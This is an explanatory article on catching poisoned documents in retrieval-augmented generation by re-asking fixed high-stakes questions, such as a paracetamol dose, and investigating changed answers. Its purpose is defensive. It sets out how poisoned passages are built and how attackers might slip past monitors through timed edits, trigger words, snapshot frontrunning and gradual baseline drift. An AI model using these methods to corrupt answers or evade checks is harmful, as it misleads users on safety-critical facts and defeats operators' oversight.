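# Detecting poisoned retrieval by monitoring answers to fixed high-stakes questions

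## How poisoned documents change answers, and how repeated questions can reveal it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use RAG for compliance assistants and internal help desks, and Bing and Google use it to write answers in their search engines. Its main advantage is that an operator can keep the answers current by changing the corpus, the collection of documents the system searches, without retraining the model.

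Anyone who can add or edit a document in the corpus may be able to change the system's answers. Corpus poisoning means planting or editing documents so that the system gives an answer the attacker has chosen. Often the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can maliciously edit Wikipedia if the corpus draws on it, or publish a fake news page if the corpus draws on the open web. An insider can plant a text in a company's private collection.

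An operator can notice a poisoning attack by asking the system the same sensitive questions on a schedule, comparing each answer with one that somebody has checked and approved, and looking into any answer that has changed.

### From document to answer

A RAG system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. As Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) describe in *When Knowledge Changes*, software splits every document into short passages, and a neural network called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors.

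When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the search component, then fetches the passages whose vectors lie nearest to it, typically five or ten of them. The software pastes these passages into a prompt together with the question, and the language model writes an answer from that prompt. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, each passage $T_i$ in the corpus gets a score for the question $Q$,

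$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the two vectors (sometimes one and the same model) and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close they are. The $k$ passages with the highest scores go to the model. Nothing in this formula measures whether a passage is true. A passage earns its place by resembling the question.

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that answers questions from its prescribing guidance, and a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The retriever fetches a few passages on paracetamol dosing, and the model uses them to answer 4 g. To change that answer, an attacker has to get a different passage into the retrieved set.

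### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues define two conditions that an attack must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the planted passage must be among those the retriever fetches for the target question. Under the generation condition, the language model must give the attacker's answer when it has that passage as context. Their attack meets these conditions with two pieces of text joined end to end.

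PoisonedRAG builds each poisoned passage from two parts, one that leads the model to a false answer and one that gets the passage retrieved. For the first part, the attacker asks GPT-4 to write about 30 words that would lead a reader to the false answer, tests them on a model, and asks again if they fail. This took fewer than three attempts on average. For the second part, the attacker puts a copy of the question in front, because no text resembles a question more closely than the question itself. This works in the black-box setting, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can use them to tune the wording. In both settings, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model that writes the answers.

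The preprint of the same work, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), compares the full attack, which puts a copy of the question in front of a false claim, with attacks that use only one of the two. On questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, planting copies of the question alone filled every retrieved slot with planted text but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Planting the false claim alone succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 97% for the full attack, because only about half of the retrieved passages were then the attacker's. On a second set, HotpotQA, the false claim alone succeeded every time. A plainly written false document can therefore be enough when its subject closely matches the question, so operators should not expect poisoned documents to look odd.

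*PoisonedRAG* is the founding paper on attacks of this kind, and it reports a success rate of about 90% with five planted texts per question in a corpus of millions. Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. The corpora held 2.7 million Wikipedia texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA, and 8.8 million web texts for MS-MARCO. They tested eight language models, namely PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. In the black-box setting, success ranged from 88% to 99% and exceeded 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and corpus.

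Those models are old, and the test also favored the attacker in another way. The retriever fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually had no genuine passage to weigh against the false ones. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever fetched more than five. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) objects that such a set-up tests whether a model follows a context the attacker has filled, and hardly tests how it handles conflicting evidence.

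That objection does not apply to later attacks that need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question, and the attack Chang, Li and colleagues described in *One Shot Dominance* also needed only one. Korn then tested four RAG system designs against a version of CorruptRAG whose planted text says the correct answer is out of date. All four used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the test covered 921 questions from Natural Questions. In the plain design, with at most one poisoned passage among the ten retrieved, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. In the most resistant design, where the model writes small programs to search and cross-check a larger body of text on the topic, the attack succeeded on 24.4%.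 Without an attack, both designs were right about 92% of the time.

So the 90% figure does not apply to every system, and attacks succeed less often against more careful designs. But a success rate of one in four is still high when the question is about a drug dose and each attempt takes only one document.

### The monitoring loop

The monitor starts from a list of monitored questions: fixed, high-stakes questions with an established answer. For each of them the operator stores a baseline, which consists of the approved answer together with the documents, model version and settings that produced it. For the paracetamol question the baseline answer is 4 g. From then on the monitor repeats five steps:

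1. **Ask.** On each run, a scheduled pass through all the monitored questions, the monitor sends the paracetamol question to the live system just as a user would.
2. **Compare.** It checks the new answer against the baseline for output drift, meaning a change in meaning. "No more than 4 grams in 24 hours" is a new wording of the same answer and does not count.
3. **Alert.** One morning the answer comes back as 6 g, a dangerous overstatement. The change exceeds what the alarm rule allows, so the monitor issues an alert.
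4. **Investigate.** A person compares the passages behind the new answer with those in the baseline, finds one that was not there before, and looks up its provenance, the record of where the document came from, who changed it and when.
5. **Approve or repair.** If the passage came from an unknown uploader, the operator removes it, asks again, and confirms that the answer has returned to 4 g.

The fifth step can also end with the new answer being approved. Suppose the hospital's own pharmacy committee had tightened its guidance the day before, changing the answer to 3 g. The alert would have looked the same, but the investigator would find a legitimate update, made by people entitled to make it, and approve 3 g as the new baseline. An alert with no attack behind it is a false positive. The comparison in step two cannot distinguish a false positive from an attack, because a changed document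 changes the answer in both cases, so only the investigation can tell them apart.

Most published defences examine the documents instead of the answer. Some check documents as they are added. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a scheme that lets new documents into search results at once but hides any whose checks have not finished by a deadline. Holding every document back until it had passed was safer, but in their tests clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds. Under the deadline scheme, any poison that the detector wrongly passed stayed visible. Other defences filter passages between retrieval and generation, as *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes. Such filters depend on assumptions about what poisoned passages look like, and they will also remove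 some honest documents. *GuardRAG* (2026) relies on poisoned passages clustering more tightly than honest ones, which a single planted document cannot do. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, found that poisoned documents often stay close in meaning to clean ones, and they argue that clustering filters struggle when an attacker mixes several methods. *When Context Bites* (2026) looks inside the language model for a collapse in its attention, the weighting that governs how much each part of the input counts, but an operator who rents a model over the internet usually has no such access. The monitor uses only the answer, so it needs neither assumptions about poisoned passages nor access to the model's internals. However, it can only report a false answer that the system is already giving, whereas a filter can stop a false passage before any user receives an answer based on it.

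### The state of the direct evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an end-to-end trial of such a monitor, in which researchers poison a working RAG system, run the monitor alongside it, and count the attacks it catches and misses and the false positives. We therefore have to infer its performance from how its parts perform.

Two sources recommend repeated testing, but neither gives a measured detection rate. *General controls*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises operators to test a model's behaviour frequently against a suitable test set, because this can expose sudden changes caused by data poisoning, and to investigate when behaviour shifts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of high-value test cases after every major corpus update and comparing the outputs with earlier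 baselines. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a method for tracing a bad answer back to the planted text, assumes that the operator learns of bad answers "via user feedback or monitoring".

Some proposals for tracking change would miss the paracetamol attack. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions of a system as the share of requests on which the type of outcome differs, where types include answering, abstaining and passing the matter to a human. Replying "4 g" and replying "6 g" both count as answering, so the drift on that question is zero. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also checking correctness separately.

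The experiment closest to a working monitor is *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026), which involved no attacker. Ning and Li asked a RAG system 400 questions twice each, enlarged its corpus sevenfold while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, and then asked each question twice more. On 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times before the expansion and a different answer both times after it. The share of correct answers fell by only 1.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that repeated questions can reveal corpus changes that barely affect average accuracy. However, a monitor of this kind could also raise false alarms, since a tenth of the answers changed without any attack. The study recommends a similar procedure for vetting corpus updates but does not test it.

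Kim and colleagues made more than 28,000 deliberate changes to corpora and retrieved passages, then checked whether the answers stayed the same when the change was irrelevant noise and changed when a fact had changed. Measured against the known correct answers, their before-and-after check scored between 0.927 and 1.000 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false reports and has a maximum of 1. The best of the standard quality metrics they tried, which grade answers without a before-and-after comparison, scored 0.570. However, their testers had made each change themselves, so they knew what the right response was. Researchers who build attacks have a similar advantage. *ToxicRAG* (2026) scores its attack by giving a judge the answers from before and after poisoning, along with the false answer the attacker wanted. A monitor has the before and after answers but does not know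 which false answer the attacker wanted.

Another objection is that the whole approach is impractical. *PoisonedRAG* considers checking the retrieved texts by hand whenever an answer is wrong, and dismisses the idea as too slow because wrong answers have many other causes. That is a reasonable objection when an operator starts with a user's complaint and a corpus of millions of texts. It is weaker if the operator has stored the passages behind the last good answer and can compare that short list with the current one, though nobody has measured how much time this saves.

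The parts combine by multiplication. For an attack that succeeds in changing answers,

$$P(\text{alert} \mid \text{successful attack}) = c \times m \times a,$$

where $c$ is the chance that the monitor asks a question whose answer the poison has changed, $m$ the chance that the comparison then registers the change, and $a$ the chance that the alarm rule turns a registered change into an alert. With invented values of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.9, the monitor catches about 26% of successful attacks. A flawless comparison and a flawless alarm rule would raise that only to 30%. The choice of questions sets the ceiling.

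One encouraging result on $c$ comes from *PoisonedRAG*, which tested a defence in which GPT-4 reworded each target question so that a planted text opening with the original wording might no longer match. The attack still mostly worked. Black-box success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. A monitor's question therefore need not match the wording the attacker had in mind. It must still match the subject, because a poisoned page about ibuprofen would leave the paracetamol answer at 4 g.

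## Choosing the questions, recording the baseline and what escapes the monitor

A hospital assistant may face thousands of different high-stakes questions. Monitoring each one takes staff time, because somebody has to check the answer before it can serve as a baseline and then investigate every alert. The operator therefore has to choose which questions to monitor, and some that look suitable would never reveal an attack.

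### What makes a good monitored question

A good monitored question is one where a wrong answer would do harm and the right answer is short enough to check at a glance. An authority outside the system, such as a regulator or the hospital's pharmacy committee, must endorse the right answer, and the operator must know how often that answer normally changes.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) gives ten questions about American taxes and benefits that are close to what this monitor needs. One asks for the monthly premium for Medicare Part B, a public medical insurance. The correct answer is $185, and the attacker changes it to $195. Another asks for the yearly limit on contributions to a 401(k), a workplace pension, which the attacker changes from the correct $23,500 to $24,500. Few readers would find the false figures odd, so it helps to have a stored answer to compare them with.

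The same list shows why it matters how often a correct answer changes. It gives $943 as the correct monthly rate for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes who are old or disabled. That was the rate for 2024, whereas $185 was the Medicare premium for 2025. Both amounts normally change every January. If a monitored question leaves out the year, its correct answer will change on a date the operator knows in advance. If the question names the year, the answer should stay the same, and any change is suspicious. But users rarely name the year, and a false page about the current premium might not affect the answer to the dated question, so it makes sense to ask both versions.

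A monitor that uses questions with short answers still covers likely targets. In Korn's test, 119 of the 921 questions produced the attacker's answer in all four RAG designs and 114 produced it in none. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters in the first group and 56 in the second. Korn suggests, only as a hypothesis, that a name or a number has more believable false substitutes than an explanation does.

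The answers must also come from the corpus, but a language model may answer from facts it learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 18 "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably missing from the corpus. A system that relies only on its documents should decline to answer them, so even a correct answer counts as a violation.

An operator can adapt the idea by removing the documents behind a candidate question from a copy of the system, then asking the question. The paracetamol question would probably be a poor sensor, because the 4 g limit appears in many public texts and the model might well give it without any document. Such a question can still reveal an attack, since models often follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. But its answer may also stay correct while poison changes the answers to questions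 the model knows less about. A question about the hospital's own rule on when a nurse must call the duty pharmacist would make a better sensor.

### Why each question needs several wordings

Adaptive RAG systems decide for each question whether to search the corpus. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to rewrite 600 questions, producing two versions of each with the same meaning. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the rewrites reversed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases. A monitor that always uses one wording could therefore get a correct answer from the model's memory every day, while a nurse who phrases the question differently gets an answer from the poisoned passage.

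Wording also affects whether the answer is right. Jang and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 63.4% to 50.6% when software added spelling errors to a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) also reports large differences in performance after slight changes to the question, this time in systems that always search. It covers twelve such systems, built from four retrievers and three language models.

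Each wording of a question needs its own baseline. If the operator compared the answer to a misspelled question with the baseline for the correctly spelled version, the monitor would report differences unrelated to the corpus.

The best source of wordings is what users type. For the paracetamol question, these might include a hurried version with a typing error, one that uses a brand name, and one that comes up halfway through a conversation. The conversational version matters because many assistants rewrite a question using the earlier conversation, so the same question could retrieve different documents for the monitor and the nurse. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that attacks worked less well on a system that rewrites questions this way, which they attributed to the rewriting changing the passages retrieved.

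More wordings mean more queries. With 200 questions, four wordings each and four runs a day, the monitor sends 3,200 queries daily. At Korn's rough estimates of cost per question, these queries cost a little over $1 a day for a plain design and about $200 a day for the most attack-resistant one. Staff time to approve the 800 baselines probably costs more than the plain design's queries ever will.

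### What to store with each answer

The monitor can detect a change using only an approved answer, but an investigator needs a record of everything that went into that answer to find out why it changed.

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The approved answer, with its key fact marked | Comparison with later answers |
| The exact wording of the question | Two runs are comparable only if they asked the same thing |
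| Identifiers of the fetched passages, in order | Shows which passages are new, missing or moved |
| A hash and a full copy of each passage | The hash reveals an edit, and the copy shows what it was |
| Versions of the language model, embedding model and retriever | Any of them can change an answer while the corpus stays the same |
| The prompt, the number of passages fetched and the model's settings | The same reason |
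| The authority, the approver, the date and the next expected change | Shows who stands behind the answer and when it should change |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so hashes can reveal when an attacker with editing rights has changed a document but left its identifier alone. Patil tried this attack by replacing 20 documents with copies in which one number differed, such as 1789 instead of 1788. The vectors of the old and new versions had an average similarity of 0.9964 out of 1. RAGShield's checks, which cover only newly added documents, missed all of these edits, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Comparing hashes would have exposed every edit.

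Hashes also change for harmless reasons. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that of 3.3 million web images collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably just been resized or recompressed. Reformatting a page in a text corpus can likewise change its hash, so an investigator can use a mismatch to decide where to look but can conclude little else from it.

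The model version matters because models differ in how often they follow planted instructions. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, such instructions produced the attacker's answer 94% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 65% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but any upgrade can change how often an attack succeeds. A poisoned passage that had no effect on one model for months may start to work on its successor, so an alert that follows a model change can still be the result of an attack.

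For the same reason, the monitor should store the fetched passages on every run, even when the answer has not changed. In Korn's plain design, plainly written false passages reached the model on about 61.5% of the questions. On nearly half of those, the attack failed and the answer stayed correct, but comparing the lists of fetched passages would have revealed the planted text.

A single stored answer per question may also be too few. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses fixed questions to look for hidden malicious behaviour in a model, and keeps four baseline answers for each, so that a new answer need only resemble one of them. This approach suits a retrieval monitor well, but the monitor needs different questions, because the paper's ten ask for things like the capital of France, which any model can answer without a corpus.

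### Coverage

Suppose users might ask $N$ high-stakes questions, the operator monitors $n$ of them, and an attacker changes the answers to $q$ of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the changed answers belongs to a monitored question is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{q}.$$

Each target has a chance of $1-n/N$ of falling outside the list, and the attacker needs all $q$ to do so. The formula is approximate because it allows the attacker to pick the same question twice, which makes almost no difference when $N$ is large. With 5,000 high-stakes questions it gives these values:

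| Monitored questions | 1 target | 10 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A monitor of 200 questions is thus a reasonable way to detect a broad campaign, but it works poorly against an attacker who wants to change one particular answer. A 50% chance of detecting an attack on a single answer would require monitoring 2,500 questions.

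Real attackers do not choose questions at random. If they target the most damaging answers and the operator has picked questions by the same standard, coverage improves. Suppose the 200 monitored questions make up only 4% of all questions but draw 30% of attacks. The monitor then covers a single target with probability 30%, and at least one of ten targets with probability 97%. But an attacker who has seen the list can avoid it, which reduces coverage to zero. The formula also assumes that each poisoned document affects one question. A false page about paracetamol may change the answers on adult doses, children's doses and overdoses together, so monitoring 200 questions on 200 topics gives better coverage than monitoring 200 questions on 20 topics.

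An operator with enough approved baselines could also monitor a fresh random 200 of the 5,000 questions each day. Any one target then has a 4% chance of being checked each day, and the formula applies with days in place of targets. If poison affects only one answer, the chance of checking that question is 34% within ten days and 87% within fifty. A fixed list that omits the question would never detect the poison, however long it stays. But rotating through all the questions requires somebody to approve and maintain 5,000 baselines, so a permanent core of the worst cases plus a small rotating sample is probably more practical.

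### How much attack success depends on the corpus and the design

The formula uses the number of changed answers. An attacker who plants documents for ten questions will usually change fewer than ten answers, and how many depends heavily on what else the corpus contains.

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 poisoning attacks against one standard set-up, in which GPT-4o-mini answered from five retrieved passages. They then repeated the attacks after adding more texts with the correct answer to each corpus, in a medium and a large expansion. On Natural Questions, success fell as follows:

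| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, in the variant Korn used | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original corpus, retrieval returned only one correct passage for most questions, which left room for planted ones. In the expanded versions, several correct passages ranked high and outweighed the false text. The operator can therefore also choose questions by how many documents support the correct answer. If wrong answers to two questions would do equal harm, the question with fewer supporting documents should take priority. For example, the dose of a rarely used drug may appear on only one page, which makes it easier to overturn than an answer that appears in a dozen guidelines.

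The system's design matters about as much. Korn's plain design was at 81.9% and the most resistant one at 24.4%. A design that can search repeatedly was at 43.8%, and one in which several copies of the model debate the passages was at 45.5%. The debating system also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions when nobody was attacking it. The most resistant design read about 2,600 passages per question while the plain one read ten, so its advantage may come partly from diluting the planted text, as in the expanded corpora. Korn acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from better reasoning.

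Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved passages more carefully before the language model sees them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker trained on ordinary documents cut the success rate of a CorruptRAG attack from 85.8% to 3.0%. The success rate of plain disinformation, which uses no tricks to get retrieved, fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. They then built an attack that gets past rerankers, so the drop to 3.0% applies to older attacks.

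If $s$ is the chance that a planted document changes its target answer, the chance that an attack aimed at $q$ questions changes a monitored one is about $1-(1-sn/N)^q$. With $n=200$ of $N=5{,}000$ questions monitored and $q=10$ targets, this is 28% for Korn's plain design and 9% for the most resistant one. A more resistant system gives users fewer wrong answers, so monitoring is also less likely to detect an attack on it.

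Since $s$ varies so much, operators should measure it on their own systems. One way is to plant a false passage for each candidate question in a private copy of the corpus and see which answers change. *raginject*, an open-source testing tool, automates a similar test with planted instructions. It inserts a document, asks a question and deletes the document, then reports separately how often the retriever fetched the document and how often the model followed its instructions. A question whose answer never changes in such a test is unlikely to reveal a real attack.

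### Timing and frontrunning

The monitor can miss poison that affects a monitored question if the poison is added and removed between runs. If runs are $T$ hours apart and the poison stays in place for $L$ hours, starting at a time unrelated to the schedule, the probability that a run occurs while it is there is $L/T$, or 1 if $L$ is at least $T$. For poison that lasts six hours, this probability is 25% with daily runs and 100% with runs every six hours.

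That calculation fails once the attacker knows the schedule. An attacker who can edit the corpus could plant a document just after one run and remove it just before the next, and a monitor that runs at fixed times would never detect it.

Timing an edit to a known event in this way resembles frontrunning, which in data poisoning means making a malicious edit shortly before somebody takes a snapshot of the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* first described the attack. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but many datasets draw on snapshots of the English edition that Wikipedia takes on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit that is live when the software reaches its page stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer later reverts it. The software works through the pages in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it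 would reach a given page, in most cases to within about half an hour. They allowed another half hour for uncertainty in their measurements and estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the snapshot. About 32% of reversions take longer than that. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they noted that bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

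The study concerned training data, but a RAG corpus built from the same snapshots inherits the false text. This poison is easier for an answer monitor to detect than poison that disappears before each run, because it stays in the corpus at least until the operator loads the next snapshot. A daily run therefore has many chances to encounter it.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts recommends that collectors take snapshots in random order, or freeze edits for long enough to review them. Randomness helps a monitor too, though the details matter. Suppose the operator divides the day into four six-hour blocks and starts a run at one random moment in each. Take six-hour poison that begins a fraction $u$ of the way through a block. It escapes only if the run in that block has already happened, which has probability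 $u$, and the run in the next block comes after the poison has gone, which has probability $1-u$. The chance of escape is

$$u(1-u) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

So even an attacker who knows the scheme and picks the best starting time faces a 75% chance that a run takes place while the poison is live. Completely random times that average four a day would give only 63%, because the runs sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. The operator should also shuffle the questions, because otherwise anyone who notices the start of a long run can work out when a particular question will come up, as with Wikipedia's pages.

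Keeping the question list secret matters at least as much as asking the questions at random times, because an attacker who has the list knows which answers to leave alone. Insiders are the main difficulty, since the people who maintain the corpus are best placed to poison it. They should not be able to read the list or find the monitor's queries in a shared log, and those queries should look like any other user's. The pharmacy committee can still announce every change to its guidance in advance without knowing which changes the monitor will detect.

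How often to run the questions depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do between runs. The joint guidance bases the interval for checking data on the application, and recommends continuous performance monitoring where the stakes are high, as in health care.

### What escapes the monitor

A denial-of-service attack is easy to notice because it makes the system refuse to answer, and "I don't know" plainly differs from a baseline answer such as "4 g". An untargeted attack, which tries to degrade all answers, is likely to affect at least one monitored question. The attacks that escape the monitor affect a narrower range of questions.

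Poison aimed at an unmonitored question is the most common gap, and only better coverage closes it. The monitor can also miss poisoning that takes effect only on questions containing particular trigger words, which *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines. If the trigger is the brand name Panadol, a nurse who uses that name gets the false dose, while the monitor's question about paracetamol returns the true one. Adding brand names and local abbreviations to the monitored wordings helps against obvious triggers, but no list can include every possible trigger.

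It is still unclear how well such attacks work. Zhang and colleagues tested three that aim to make a system refuse whenever the trigger appears. On Natural Questions, one succeeded 99% of the time, another 35% and the third never. With the large expansion of the corpus, none succeeded more than 3% of the time. Two of the three did worse than their inventors had reported, so the low figures may be partly because the attacks are hard to reproduce.

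Slanted answers are even harder to catch. Yang and colleagues list manipulating opinions on controversial topics among the attack goals researchers have studied. A slanted answer on paracetamol might still give 4 g as the limit but add that most clinicians consider it over-cautious, or leave out the warning about liver disease. A monitor that checks only the limit would miss either change. Questions with short, checkable answers are the easiest to monitor, but because the answers are short, they reveal little about tone, emphasis and omission. The operator can add a question to monitor an essential warning ("Who should take less than the usual maximum?"), but there is no single right answer to compare against when checking for a general shift in attitude.

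The monitor also misses poison in files that its account cannot access. If the assistant shows each department only its own files, poison in the intensive care folder will not affect a question asked from a general ward account. Separate monitoring accounts for the most sensitive groups would fix this, but each would need its own set of baselines.

### When the baseline itself is wrong

This method assumes that the approved answer was right. If the poison was in the corpus before the operator recorded the baseline, and the approver accepted a false answer because it looked sensible, the monitor compares later answers with a false one. It raises no alert while users read 6 g, then raises one when somebody removes the poisoned page. The approver therefore has to check each answer against the authority's own publication, obtained from outside the corpus.

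Patil's experiments with RAGShield give some idea of how much a contaminated baseline weakens a defence. RAGShield compares new documents with those already in the corpus, so, like an answer monitor, it depends on a clean reference. Patil planted false documents in the corpus before switching RAGShield on. Later attacks succeeded 0% of the time when up to 2% of the corpus was already poisoned, 5.7% when 5% was, and 12.9% at 10%, 15% and 20%.

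Patil takes the levelling-off as a sign that some of the checks keep working. But a defence that lets through 12.9% of attacks may be contributing very little, because in the main experiment, attacks on the same kind of corpus with no defence succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time.

The experiment was also small. The published confidence intervals fit about 70 trials per setting, which would make 5.7% four successful attacks. The result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.2%. The corpus held 500 passages, while a real one may hold millions. Patil simulated the digital signatures and the rival defences, and assessed the effect on final answers through ten written scenarios without running a deployed language model. The experiment supports the general point that a contaminated reference weakens detection, but an operator should not treat 2% as a safe level.

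An attacker can also shift a clean baseline a little at a time. Suppose the alarm rule tolerates numerical differences of up to 5%, and the monitor stores each accepted answer as the new baseline. Ten successive increases of 5% would take the paracetamol limit from 4 g to 6.5 g without an alert. Human approval does not fully prevent this if the reviewer sees only the latest baseline and the new answer, because every step looks minor. Several of Patil's false figures differ from the true ones by about one such step, such as the 3.3% increase in the standard tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500.

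The joint guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual changes in a system's behaviour probably reflect natural drift in the data and that abrupt changes more likely point to an attacker. This is sensible when the attacker moves quickly, but it makes a patient attacker harder to catch, because a series of small changes can pass for natural drift.

The remedy is to keep the original baseline and every approved successor, and to compare each new answer with both the authority's current figure and the last accepted answer. No answer should become a baseline automatically, and whoever approves a change should have to cite a dated publication from outside the corpus. The guidance recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger for changes to data. Approvals should be recorded in one too, so that nobody can alter the record of how the baseline went from 4 g to 6.5 g without being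 noticed.

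## Deciding whether an answer has changed

After each run, the monitor has to compare the new answers with their baselines. If it misses a change in meaning, users go on reading the false answer and nobody looks for the cause. If it flags an answer that has only been reworded, somebody has to investigate it needlessly.

Suppose the baseline for the paracetamol question is "4 g in 24 hours" and four later runs produce differently worded responses. "Eight 500 mg tablets a day" is the same amount. "3 g in 24 hours" is a stricter limit that some labels give, so it is safe but still a different answer. "8 g in 24 hours" is dangerous. The fourth response is a refusal to give dosing advice. The table shows how five methods would probably judge these responses, though the verdicts are illustrative and were not measured.

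| Method | Eight 500 mg tablets | 3 g | 8 g | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct verdict* | *Same* | *Changed* | *Changed* | *Changed* |
| Exact text match | Changed (wrong) | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Embedding similarity | Changed (wrong) | Same (wrong) | Same (wrong) | Changed |
| Two-way entailment | Changed (wrong) | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Language model as judge | Same | Changed | Changed | Changed, if its instructions cover refusals |
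| Value extraction | Same, if it multiplies tablets by strength | Changed | Changed | Changed, if a missing value counts |

### Exact text match

The simplest method checks whether two answers are identical, usually after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. It takes almost no compute and never misses a changed figure, but it also flags every rewording, and language models reword their answers constantly. The operator could ask the system to reply with only a number and a unit, but then the monitor's questions would no longer look like a user's.

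Exact matching can work surprisingly well for very short answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) detects wrong answers by checking whether different prompts and models agree, and counts answers as agreeing only if they match exactly. Using a small entailment model instead, which can recognise paraphrases, made detection slightly worse on both sets of short questions tested. Exact matching is a sensible first step in a monitor because an answer identical to the baseline needs no further comparison.

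### Embedding similarity

An embedding model can turn both answers into vectors, as the retriever does with passages. The monitor then computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the monitor treats the answers as the same. Patil estimates that this check takes roughly 50 milliseconds, compared with 500 or more for a language model.

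Embedding similarity barely changes when only the numbers in a text change. In a later version of the RAGShield study, Patil made 174 changes to figures in 12 passages written like government documents. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998. With the same embedding model, the average similarity was 0.9989 both for figures altered by less than 1% and for figures that more than doubled.

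Many embedding models compute a vector for each token, meaning a word or part of a word, and average them. If a text has $n$ tokens and the number occupies $t$ of them, Patil's argument is that changing the number moves the average by at most

$$\frac{t}{n}\,B,$$

where $B$ is the largest change in any one token's vector. In a passage of 200 tokens, a two-token number contributes 1% of the average. Nor does $B$ grow with the arithmetic difference, because the model handles "15" and "65" as two items of vocabulary and not as quantities. Patil presents this as a proof that no embedding-based defence can work. That goes too far, since in modern embedding models each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it, so a new number changes them all. But the measurements show that the effect is tiny in practice.

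Patil also built 430 attacks by changing amounts in real publications of the IRS, the American tax agency. A defence that used only embedding similarity missed 81.6% of them. In a separate test of 100 attacks on a mostly Wikipedia corpus, four defences that Patil classes as embedding-based missed between 79% and 90%. The paper's abstract gives that range for the IRS attacks, but its detailed results give it for the smaller test. Patil rebuilt three of the four defences from published descriptions, so the originals may perform differently.

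All these tests compared documents, whereas a monitor compares generated answers. Answers are shorter, so a changed number moves the vector further, but not far enough. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers from a language model and replaced only the key fact, for instance by naming Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The true and false versions had an average similarity of 0.91. When they paired a correct full sentence with just the correct name, the same embedding model gave an average of only 0.36. A false answer in familiar words therefore scores much closer to the baseline than a true answer in a different form, so no similarity threshold can flag the first and accept the second.

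Hoche and colleagues then trained the embedding model to separate right answers from wrong ones. The average fell to 0.45 for the changed facts and rose to 0.57 for the sentence and the bare name. These averages are in the right order, but they are only 0.12 apart, which leaves little room for a threshold.

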